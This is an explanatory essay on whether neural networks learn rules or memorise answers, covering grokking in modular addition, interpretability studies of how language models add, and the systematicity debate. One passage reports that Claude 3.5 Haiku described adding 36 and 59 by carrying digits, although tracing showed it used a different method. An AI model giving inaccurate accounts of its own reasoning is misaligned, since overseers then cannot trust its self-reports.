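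Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model tested without written working fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If the models had stayed 99% accurate on each step, that drop would have taken about 69 steps. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the models were more likely to err when they could see their earlier errors. When the researchers added errors to the record, later accuracy fell further.

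Reasoning models largely avoided this effect. When models had to process many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps if it did not write out its working. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a solution for twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A program split the task into single moves, asked a model for each move separately, discarded suspicious answers and collected votes until one answer was far enough ahead. Without such help, a model would have needed an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing.

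### Written steps and whose ability they show

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces each token. Column addition takes more steps as the numbers get longer. But if the model writes down each digit and carry, that text becomes part of its input, and the same layers can use the earlier results when they run again for the next token. Theorists have proved that a transformer with enough written steps can in principle carry out any computation.

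Extra steps matter for other machines too. He and Wu programmed their counter machine with the school method of multiplication. It was exact up to length 100 when given about n²/2 additional steps, but scored at most 52% when it had to answer as the digits arrived.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made 13 models answer immediately, without writing out any steps, on tasks such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. Given ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of these products right. It got almost none right on problems with five to seven nested operations. At the storage rate measured by Morris and colleagues, a complete table of four-digit products would take about 740 million of the model's 397 billion parameters, so the model is large enough to have answered from a memorized table.

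Writing out intermediate steps extends the range of problem sizes a model can handle, but does not make it unlimited. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, language models that answered immediately could reliably handle only simple searches at size 128. With written reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size but still failed at binary addition.

Crediting a model and its notes with the whole procedure seems fair only if the model itself determines what to write and when to stop. In the million-step result, an outside program supplied the loop. Someone who adds correctly only while a friend points to each column in turn has shown that they know the single-column steps, but not that they know when to move left or when to stop. The sorting network also needed special training on the signal that ends a loop.

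A model with access to tools can write a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi and have a computer run it. If the program is correct, it expresses a rule for any number of disks, and the computer carries out the steps accurately. This is evidence that the model can express the rule, but not that it follows the rule when it lists the moves itself.

### What failure at great length shows

Wei argues that a model that gets less than 100% on addition hasn't learned the rule at all, because the rule has no exceptions. By that standard hardly anybody has learned to add, since people who know the method still make slips in long sums. The argument is stronger for a network with no source of random error, but even such a network can fail because it runs out of memory or precision. The pattern of errors therefore matters as well as the score.

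The input length at which errors begin can indicate what limits a network. The transformer that He and Wu tested failed just beyond its training length, which suggests that it depended on something tied to that length. Their counter machine made its first error on longer inputs when they gave it larger counters, as expected if memory was the limit.

The size of the errors may also show that one person was counting and another was estimating, even when both give wrong totals. When people count, their errors grow roughly with the square root of the number, as independent slips would, so a count four times as large has errors about twice as large. When people estimate a quantity, their errors grow in proportion to it.

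The kinds of problems a network gets wrong also help show whether it has learned a rule. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on arithmetic problems. All three were at least 97.7% accurate with two-digit numbers and less accurate with four and six digits. Problems in which a carry runs through every column were among the easiest, with at least 96.8% accuracy. The hardest had digits that suggest a long carry but don't produce one, and accuracy on these was between 66% and 74%. Someone who added column by column and occasionally slipped would not find those problems especially hard. This suggests that the models were partly responding to how the digits looked.

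Repeated attempts can help distinguish slips from a wrong rule. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but if most attempts at a move had followed the same wrong rule, the vote would have chosen the wrong move. The million-step solution therefore shows that when each move was posed separately, the model's errors were mostly slips from a correct rule for single moves.

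## What is inside networks that do arithmetic correctly

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, is a finite task, so a network that does it perfectly might have memorised every answer. If the numbers wrap at 113, there are 113² = 12,769 sums, and each answer takes about 7 bits to record. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a complete table would fit into about 24,000 parameters. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 parameters on these sums. The network was large enough to hold the table, so they had to look inside it to tell whether it had memorised the answers.

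### From memorised sums to a general method

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it by accident after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

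Memorising the training sums cannot explain the network's later success on the test sums. Even if the network treated 5 + 80 and 80 + 5 as the same sum, only about 30% of the test sums appeared in the training data with their two numbers swapped.

Once Nanda and colleagues had worked out the final network's method, they could measure how far earlier versions of the network already relied on it. They found three phases:

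- Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the general method.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually built the general method while keeping the memorised answers. Its results on unseen sums hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its results on unseen sums suddenly improved.

The change depends on weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours the general method because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not generalise. When they had enough training examples, they generalised without a delay.

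In the second phase, the network already contained a general method, so its poor test results were not evidence that it lacked a rule. Anyone who judged it by its answers would have wrongly concluded that it had only memorised.

### Adding by rotation

The network places the 113 numbers around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 80 + 50, the angles are 254.9° and 159.3°, which add up to 414.2°, or a full turn plus 54.2°. That is the angle for 17, the correct answer, since 130 − 113 = 17. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network in effect represents each number as a rotation and performs one rotation after the other.

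It does this with the sine and cosine of each angle, which give the position of a point on the circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 80 and 50, the first identity gives (−0.261)(−0.935) − (−0.965)(0.354) = 0.586, which is the cosine of the angle for 17.

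To choose an answer, the network gives every number c from 0 to 112 the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. With a single circle the margin would be tiny, since 18 would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles and arranges the numbers in a different order round each. On a circle with frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers is k times as large. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, three possible answers to 80 + 50 get these scores:

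| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17, but the second and fifth circles separate them clearly.

Evidence that the network works this way comes from its weights and from interventions. Weighted sums of the five cosine scores account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut the measure of error used in training by 70%. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports that networks that add modulo 53, 97 or 113 similarly came to concentrate on a few frequencies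 at around the time they started to generalise.

Each frequency contributes to every sum, so each is a good candidate for what Davies called a causal common factor. The method still contains a table, because the network stores a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, but this table has 113 entries instead of 12,769. The school method similarly needs only its list of single columns. The network has no entry for 114 and cannot add with any other modulus, so its rule covers a finite domain.

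A team at Google DeepMind points out that, for any finite set of inputs, one can list what each unit in a network does for each input, and so describe the network's output as a sum of lookup tables. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each unit's list would have 12,769 entries. But for 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network, a short formula using one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the list. The formula is more informative than the list because it shows what the entries have in common and lets us predict what will happen if someone removes a frequency.

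Such a formula need not exist. The same Google DeepMind team tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the process down to five layers with about 50,000 units but could not find intermediate steps that made sense. They concluded that there may be none, because knowing one athlete's sport helps little in predicting another's. A table can always describe a network on a finite task, but the quality of that description ranges from poor to the best available.

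### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the networks do not all use the same method. They called Nanda and colleagues' method, which adds numbers as angles, the clock. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply sines and cosines, which attention can help it do.

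The other method, the pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all lie on one line through the centre, running from 15° to 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 in clock arithmetic. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest the lines look like slices of pizza.

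The same algebra that gives the midpoint also reveals a weakness. If a and b are on a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second bracket gives the midpoint's direction from the centre, which depends on the sum of the two numbers. The factor in front gives its distance from the centre, which depends on their difference. When the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the distance is zero, so the midpoint has no direction. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre but have different answers.

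Using several circles helps pizza networks add numbers that are opposite each other on one circle, because those numbers may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

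Which method a network learned depended largely on attention. Zhong and colleagues replaced learned attention, to varying degrees, with a fixed average of the two inputs. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock method and those with weak attention the pizza method, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, but also got every sum right.

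A clock and a pizza are extensionally equivalent if we count only the answer each network chooses. But each network also gives a score to each of the 59 possible answers. In a pizza, the score of the right answer falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while in a clock it does not. If we count the scores as behaviour too, we might be able to tell the two methods apart without looking inside the network.

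### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us break a large modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose we want 50 + 51 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing 50 and 51 by 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3 when divided by 7. Dividing them by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13, so the answer must leave 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that meets both conditions is 10.

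This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, which 59 lacks because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie near one another on one of the circles, rather than a group with exactly the same remainder. Each group is too large to identify the answer by itself, but groups from different circles overlap at the right answer.

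The number of circles needed grows slowly with the modulus. A formula that McCracken and colleagues proved implies that, for modulus 59, five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus a thousand times larger would need only eleven frequencies.

They tested the idea on clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, with up to four layers. In the first layer of each kind, most units computed something close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Replacing these units with exact waves generally left the networks' accuracy at 100%. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the kinds of network tended to use frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups.

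This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the strategy is very loosely defined. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit whose response is a wave satisfies their theorem about groups. Finding the algorithm in every network therefore shows little more than that they all combine waves of several frequencies. This rules out networks that store a table of whole sums or count up from *a* one step at a time, but it doesn't show how a network combines the waves, which is where Zhong and colleagues saw the difference.

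Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made a stronger claim about that step, concluding that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They found that first-layer activity formed the same filled disc in both the clock and the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Adding the two points as vectors, as a pizza does, produces a filled disc, whereas a pure clock would produce a bare circle. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found that those with learned attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

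They also trained networks that received the two numbers separately, rather than already added or averaged. The first-layer activity in these networks formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one direction for each number. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so they regard the two shapes as one family.

The finding changes the explanation of how attention contributes, but much of Nanda and colleagues' account still holds, because the final scores still depend on the angle of the sum. The finding also has to be consistent with Zhong and colleagues' experiment with single circles, in which one network failed for particular differences between the inputs and the other didn't. Two networks with the same shape in one layer may still use that layer differently.

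Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe it. All of them compute the same function, and all do so by combining several periodic clues, which a lookup table for that function would not do. At a finer level, some networks differ in how the circles combine or in which sums fail when only one circle remains. Hardly any two have similar individual weights.

This helps with Quine's challenge about equivalent grammars. The question of whether two networks follow the same rule may have no answer until we specify how much detail matters. Experiments can then usually settle it. We can help judge whether a level of description is too fine or too coarse by looking at what it predicts. The distinction between clock and pizza was worth drawing because it predicted which sums would fail after someone removed the other circles.

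### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic from text along with everything else, so there is less reason to expect a single tidy method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. They used the copy to work out which features affected which others, then checked some of the results by intervening in the original model.

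The model appeared to work on the sum in two ways at once:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- The other found the last digit. It recognised that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and used a stored fact to conclude that the sum ended in 5.

The nearest number to the estimate of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this method works only if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate supplies the tens digit.

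A model of this kind seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as people do, and to combine them with an estimate, even though it could easily have memorised every sum of two numbers below 100. The small lookup table is only part of how it adds.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that one of the table's entries, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute at which an observation would end. The observation began at 6 minutes past the hour and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so it predicted 45. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

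To test whether the feature mattered, the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. This is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than the edits to facts about the Eiffel Tower, because the researchers changed something the model was already using. The result is also hard to explain if the model stored answers to whole sums, since a list of references should not activate an entry for 36 + 59.

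The model could use the result of a small sum without giving it as the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9. Other features indicated that the calculation was unfinished and helped turn the 9 into 27.

When someone asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model had calculated the sum in this conversation, and found the same estimate and last-digit features as before. The explanation describes the school method, which would have appeared many times in the model's training text. Nothing in training requires the model's explanations to match the way it calculates. In Quine's terms, the model can state a rule that doesn't guide it.

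These findings come from cases the researchers selected because the method worked. Their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of what the model was doing. The interventions make it likely that the two paths exist, but they don't rule out other ways of adding.

### A bag of heuristics or trigonometry

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already argued that language models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table for arithmetic. They studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of numbers up to 1,000. In the Llama model, the parts they identified as the arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of performance on these problems. Each operation needed only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of the later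 layers.

Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. For instance, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. This helped the model get 226 − 68 = 158. Suppose other units raise the scores of even numbers, numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5, and numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 fits all of these patterns, though each one also fits other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics.

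The researchers classified 91% of the important units as heuristics of this kind. Removing (switching off) all the units for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because several other heuristics pointed to the same answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 units per layer that should matter for a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions from early in training.

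On problems the model got wrong, slightly more units were relevant than on problems it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. The mistakes therefore did not come from having too few heuristics for a problem. One would not expect a column-by-column method to go wrong in this way.

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B very differently. They argued that these models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 along a helix, a line that winds round several circles as it advances. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In their account, the models add two numbers by combining their helices into a helix for the sum, much as a clock network adds angles. When they replaced a model's own activity with a fitted helix, much of that activity's effect on the answer remained. They did not establish exactly how the layers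 combine the helices.

The circle with a period of 10 shows how this could produce a last digit. Each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. The straight part of the helix and the circle with a period of 100 can supply the size of the answer. This separation of last digit and size resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the models are different.

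Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether we describe individual units or what large groups of units represent together. A unit that responds to even numbers is a heuristic if we look at it alone, but we would also expect to find one in a model with a circle that repeats every two steps. Similarly, each unit in the networks trained on modular addition responds to a broad group of numbers, and the answer is where the groups overlap. Nikankin and colleagues might have described those networks as bags of heuristics too.

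Two disagreements remain. Nikankin and colleagues think that wave-based features are only part of the mechanism, since the models also use ranges of numbers and other patterns. If they are right, no single formula will predict what most of the units do, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's account implies that one formula should largely do so. The other disagreement is about the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues describe features for particular pairs of endings, such as 6 and 9, but a rotation would treat every pair alike. For whole numbers, a rotation gives the same results as a table of all 100 pairs of last digits. One could try to tell them apart by moving a model's activity part of the way from a number ending in 6 to one ending in 7. A rotation should then move the sum's last digit by the same fraction, while a table has no entry for a number in between.

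Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months by first turning them into numbers, which suggests a general mechanism that the model can apply to new material. But in the 2026 tests, models had the most trouble with digits that only looked as if they would produce a long carry, so surface patterns still seem to affect the answer.

None of these mechanisms is a rule for adding numbers of any length. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so that part of Haiku's method would work for arbitrarily long numbers. The estimate would not, because it has to be within about five of the correct sum, and five becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the numbers grow. A model that estimated twenty-digit sums to within 1% could not use the estimate to choose between numbers ten apart. It would need some way of repeating the process on shorter pieces of the numbers.

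Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models receive a number of up to three digits as a single token. A model that received one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method, because the digits would already be separate.

### The same picture from orderly and tangled networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied networks whose behaviour we can see nearly all of. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the program produced slightly altered versions of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks of the same layout in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished images.

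The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures, including one of a skull, but differed greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues displayed what each unit contributed as an image. In the Picbreeder network for the skull, many of these images were symmetrical and corresponded to recognisable aspects of the picture. Changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, the images were irregular fragments, and changing a weight usually distorted the whole skull. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one aspect of the picture in several unconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes aspects that ought to be separate.

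The networks differ in much the same way as Evans's two speakers. Nobody could tell them apart from the finished pictures alone, but the same kind of change would affect them very differently. Kumar and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that better performance always brings better internal representations. They suggest that large models may have similar defects, which could make it harder for them to generalise, learn new things or be creative.

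The comparison doesn't isolate ordinary training as the cause. The Picbreeder networks produced many earlier images before the skull, and people selected them at each stage, which may have favoured networks in which a small change produced another attractive picture. The trained networks saw only the final image. Since the mouth never moved, nothing rewarded them for treating it as a separate part. The researchers also chose a few striking pictures from a site where visitors had already discarded many others, so these may be unusually orderly examples.

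Modular addition shows that ordinary training can produce an orderly result. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised answers, then replaced them with a method that used the same five frequencies in every sum. But it was trained on 3,830 related examples, with weight decay that favoured the simpler solution. A fairer test of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis would be to train a network on many skulls with their mouths open to different degrees, then check whether changing a single weight could move the mouth.

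## Whether networks build complex representations out of parts

The mouth was a separate part in only one of the two skull networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have separate parts too, and that neural networks give us no reason to expect such parts. Their evidence was systematicity, the fact that people who have certain abilities also have certain related ones. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Unlike the argument from productivity, this argument doesn't depend on there being infinitely many sentences.

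### Why some sentences come together

In a symbolic system, the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire is a structure such as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c stand for the three people. The system builds this structure by combining the four symbols, and it can combine the same symbols to build I(b, c, a), the thought that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. Inference also works on the parts. A rule that replaces the first name with "someone" leads to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and it works whoever the first name refers to. In a network, one pattern of activity might stand for the whole thought without containing anything that stands for Ann. The network might then have no pattern for the thought that Bill introduced Claire to Ann.

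Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but they presented defenders of networks with a dilemma. If a network has no parts that work like symbols, it doesn't explain systematicity. If it has such parts and works by rearranging them, it is only a way of building a symbolic system, and the symbolic theory explains the systematicity.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a tiny language to distinguish explaining behaviour from reproducing it. The language has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of all four reproduces the language perfectly and may be the most efficient way to store it. But suppose that every mind we examine has all four sentences. A list could hold any of the sixteen possible subsets of them, so it doesn't explain why we never find a mind with only three. An analysis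 into a, b and R does explain this. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why no speaker has such gaps, which is a different question from the one Evans's language raised, about which theory a single speaker has.

Symbolic theories also allow gaps. A symbolic system in which only a may come first, for example, would lack bRa and bRb. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but point out that the restriction is an extra complication that somebody would have to justify, since a symbolic system is systematic by default.

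A list might also be complete for a reason outside the mind, such as a teacher who drills every pupil in all four sentences. Evans's test of teaching a new name in a single sentence would expose this, because pupils who relied on lists would not understand the name in any other sentence. So although the demand is for an explanation, a system's behaviour on combinations left out of its training still matters.

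### Fillers and roles

Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs an explanation and proposed a kind of network to provide one. The difficulty, which psychologists call the binding problem, is combining parts without losing track of their arrangement. Suppose a network represents Ann by (2, 1) and Bill by (1, 3). If it adds them, "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" both become (3, 4), and the information about who saw whom is lost.

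Smolensky's solution, the tensor product, treats a sentence as a set of fillers in roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a fraction, in which 3 and 7 fill the roles of numerator and denominator. Each role has its own numbers too. Let the one who sees be (1, 1) and the one who is seen be (1, −1). We multiply each of the filler's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a grid with two rows and two columns, and then add the grids for Ann and Bill. In this table, each pair of numbers is one row of a grid:

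| Sentence | Ann in her role | Bill in his role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann saw Bill | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (3, −3) | (3, 1), (4, −2) |
| Bill saw Ann | (2, −2), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, −1), (4, 2) |

The sums now differ, and we can recover the names from them. To find who did the seeing in the first sentence, we multiply each row of the sum by (1, 1), add the two products in each row and halve the total. The rows give (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which are Ann's numbers. Using (1, −1) instead gives 1 and 3, which are Bill's. Recovery is exact as long as no role's numbers are a combination of the other roles' numbers.

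A network of this kind that can represent "Ann saw Bill" can also represent "Bill saw Ann", because both sentences use the same names and roles. But every number in the summed grid depends on both names, so no part of the grid stands for Ann alone.

The network can even rearrange the sentence without recovering the names. Reversing the signs in the second column turns the first sum into the second, and would do the same for any two people. This operation respects the structure of the sentence, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, but it works without picking out and moving a symbol, so it is hard to say which side of their dilemma it falls on.

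Smolensky's explanation covers networks designed this way. Most networks have no such design, so any parts in their representations must come from training.

### Learning invented languages from a few examples

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that training could meet the challenge. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 invented languages. In each language, four words stood for coloured discs and three were instructions. For example, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" "repeat the previous disc three times". The network received 14 examples from a language and a new string to translate. After training, it was tested on new languages with its weights fixed. Lake and Baroni called the method meta-learning for compositionality, because practice on many languages was supposed to teach the network how to learn another.

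Their main test language had three instructions. "Thrice" repeated a disc three times, "surround" put one disc on both sides of another, and "after" reversed the order of whatever stood on either side of it. One word appeared in the examples only once and by itself, so the network had to combine it with the instructions for the first time. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples but tried 100 other test strings, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

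The network failed on some phrases that were very similar to ones it could handle. It could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice" (written here with meanings in place of the invented words). But it got "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should give three blues followed by red, blue and red, right under only 46% of the assignments of meanings to words. Accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, though the colour should have made no difference.

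Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied how many times "thrice" repeated its disc. The network learned the rule for any number from two to eight, but not for one or nine. Every instruction in training had produced between two and eight discs. A lack of memory might explain the failure at nine, but not at one. Outside that range, the network couldn't even copy an answer that was already among its examples. Another network, trained without any rules of length four, could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. Someone with the general idea of repeating a thing n times would only need to know n. The network seems to have learned something closer to a separate pattern for each length.

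Lake and Baroni had said that their method should work only when a new language resembles those in training. That limit could account for the failures at one and nine, but not for a result in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network by the same method and tested it on languages in which one instruction reversed the order of its two arguments and another kept it. All the rules and lengths were within the training range. For strings that applied "reverse", "keep" and "reverse", the network got both the inner part and, when given the inner answer, the outer step right 98.8% of the time, but it never got the whole string right. With the two instructions exchanged, it got both parts right every time and the whole string right 2.6% of the time.

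The network usually treated "reverse, keep, reverse" as if all three instructions were "reverse". It could not consult its answers to other questions. If it could have written down the inner answer and read it back, it would presumably have succeeded, because only the outer question would have remained, and it already answered that correctly.

Willkomm and colleagues also explain why such a network can score 95% on the standard test. Of the 200 languages in that test, 178 used a combination of rule forms that had occurred in training. Their network scored 96% on familiar combinations and 95% on new pairings of familiar left and right sides of rules. But when a rule had an unfamiliar form, such as an instruction word in a new place, accuracy was between 13% and 45% for the two kinds of network they tested. The networks had therefore learned to reuse some parts, but only in arrangements that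 had occurred in training.

One reply is that people are imperfect too, so a network need only be as systematic as a person. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that an ability can be systematic even if its use is not. Someone with bad memories of a man called Bill may stumble over a sentence about him while still being able to understand it. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about the system that produces behaviour, so a network would not meet their challenge by imitating human answers, mistakes included.

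A defender of the network could also blame its failures on performance limits, but it is hard to think of a limit that would let a network repeat a disc eight times but not once. Nobody has tested the new strings on people. People might well do badly on the longer ones, but it would be very surprising if they shared the network's trouble with yellow.

These networks' failures show that success on new examples from familiar languages is poor evidence of compositional structure. But the networks are small and narrowly trained, so larger ones may still have such structure.

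### A circuit that keeps places apart from contents

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, looked inside a small transformer that had learned a simpler version of this task. Its accuracy on new problems was 94%. Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and an example shows that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The network has to work out "A S B". It proceeds roughly as follows:

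1. It works out where each colour in the example came from. Pink came from D, in third place, and blue came from B, in first place, so the pattern is third, first, third.
2. It attaches the colours in the question to their places. Red is now first and blue is third.
3. It applies the pattern to the new colours, which gives blue, red, blue.

Different attention heads (the units within a layer that each move information between tokens) handle different parts of this process. To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the place information that one head attached to A and B, so that red counted as third and blue as first. As they had predicted, the head that selects the output then shifted towards the wrong colour, and accuracy fell to 76%. Shuffling the place information at random didn't produce the same systematic shift. The change was only partial because other heads have similar functions.

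Tang and colleagues also trained probes to identify the instruction from the network's activity, and the probes did no better than chance. The network seems to have no single representation of what S means. It reads the pattern from the example each time and applies it with the same heads, whatever the pattern and colours. In Davies's terms, those heads are a causal common factor for a family of instructions.

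The family is limited, however, because each question contained only one instruction, with one or two arguments and an answer of two to five colours. A second network, trained with up to five arguments and sixteen output tokens, developed a similar circuit. But moving the instruction to the front, from "A S B" to "S A B", reduced the first network's accuracy to chance. That network could put new contents into the places, but its way of finding them depended on the instruction coming second.

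### Following a chain of variables

Programming languages distinguish names from values. After the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", the value of w is 2, which a computer finds by following the chain back. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find such values in short programs. Each program had sixteen assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the chain had one to four steps.

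The network first learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned that the number on the first or second line was often correct, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Finally, it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

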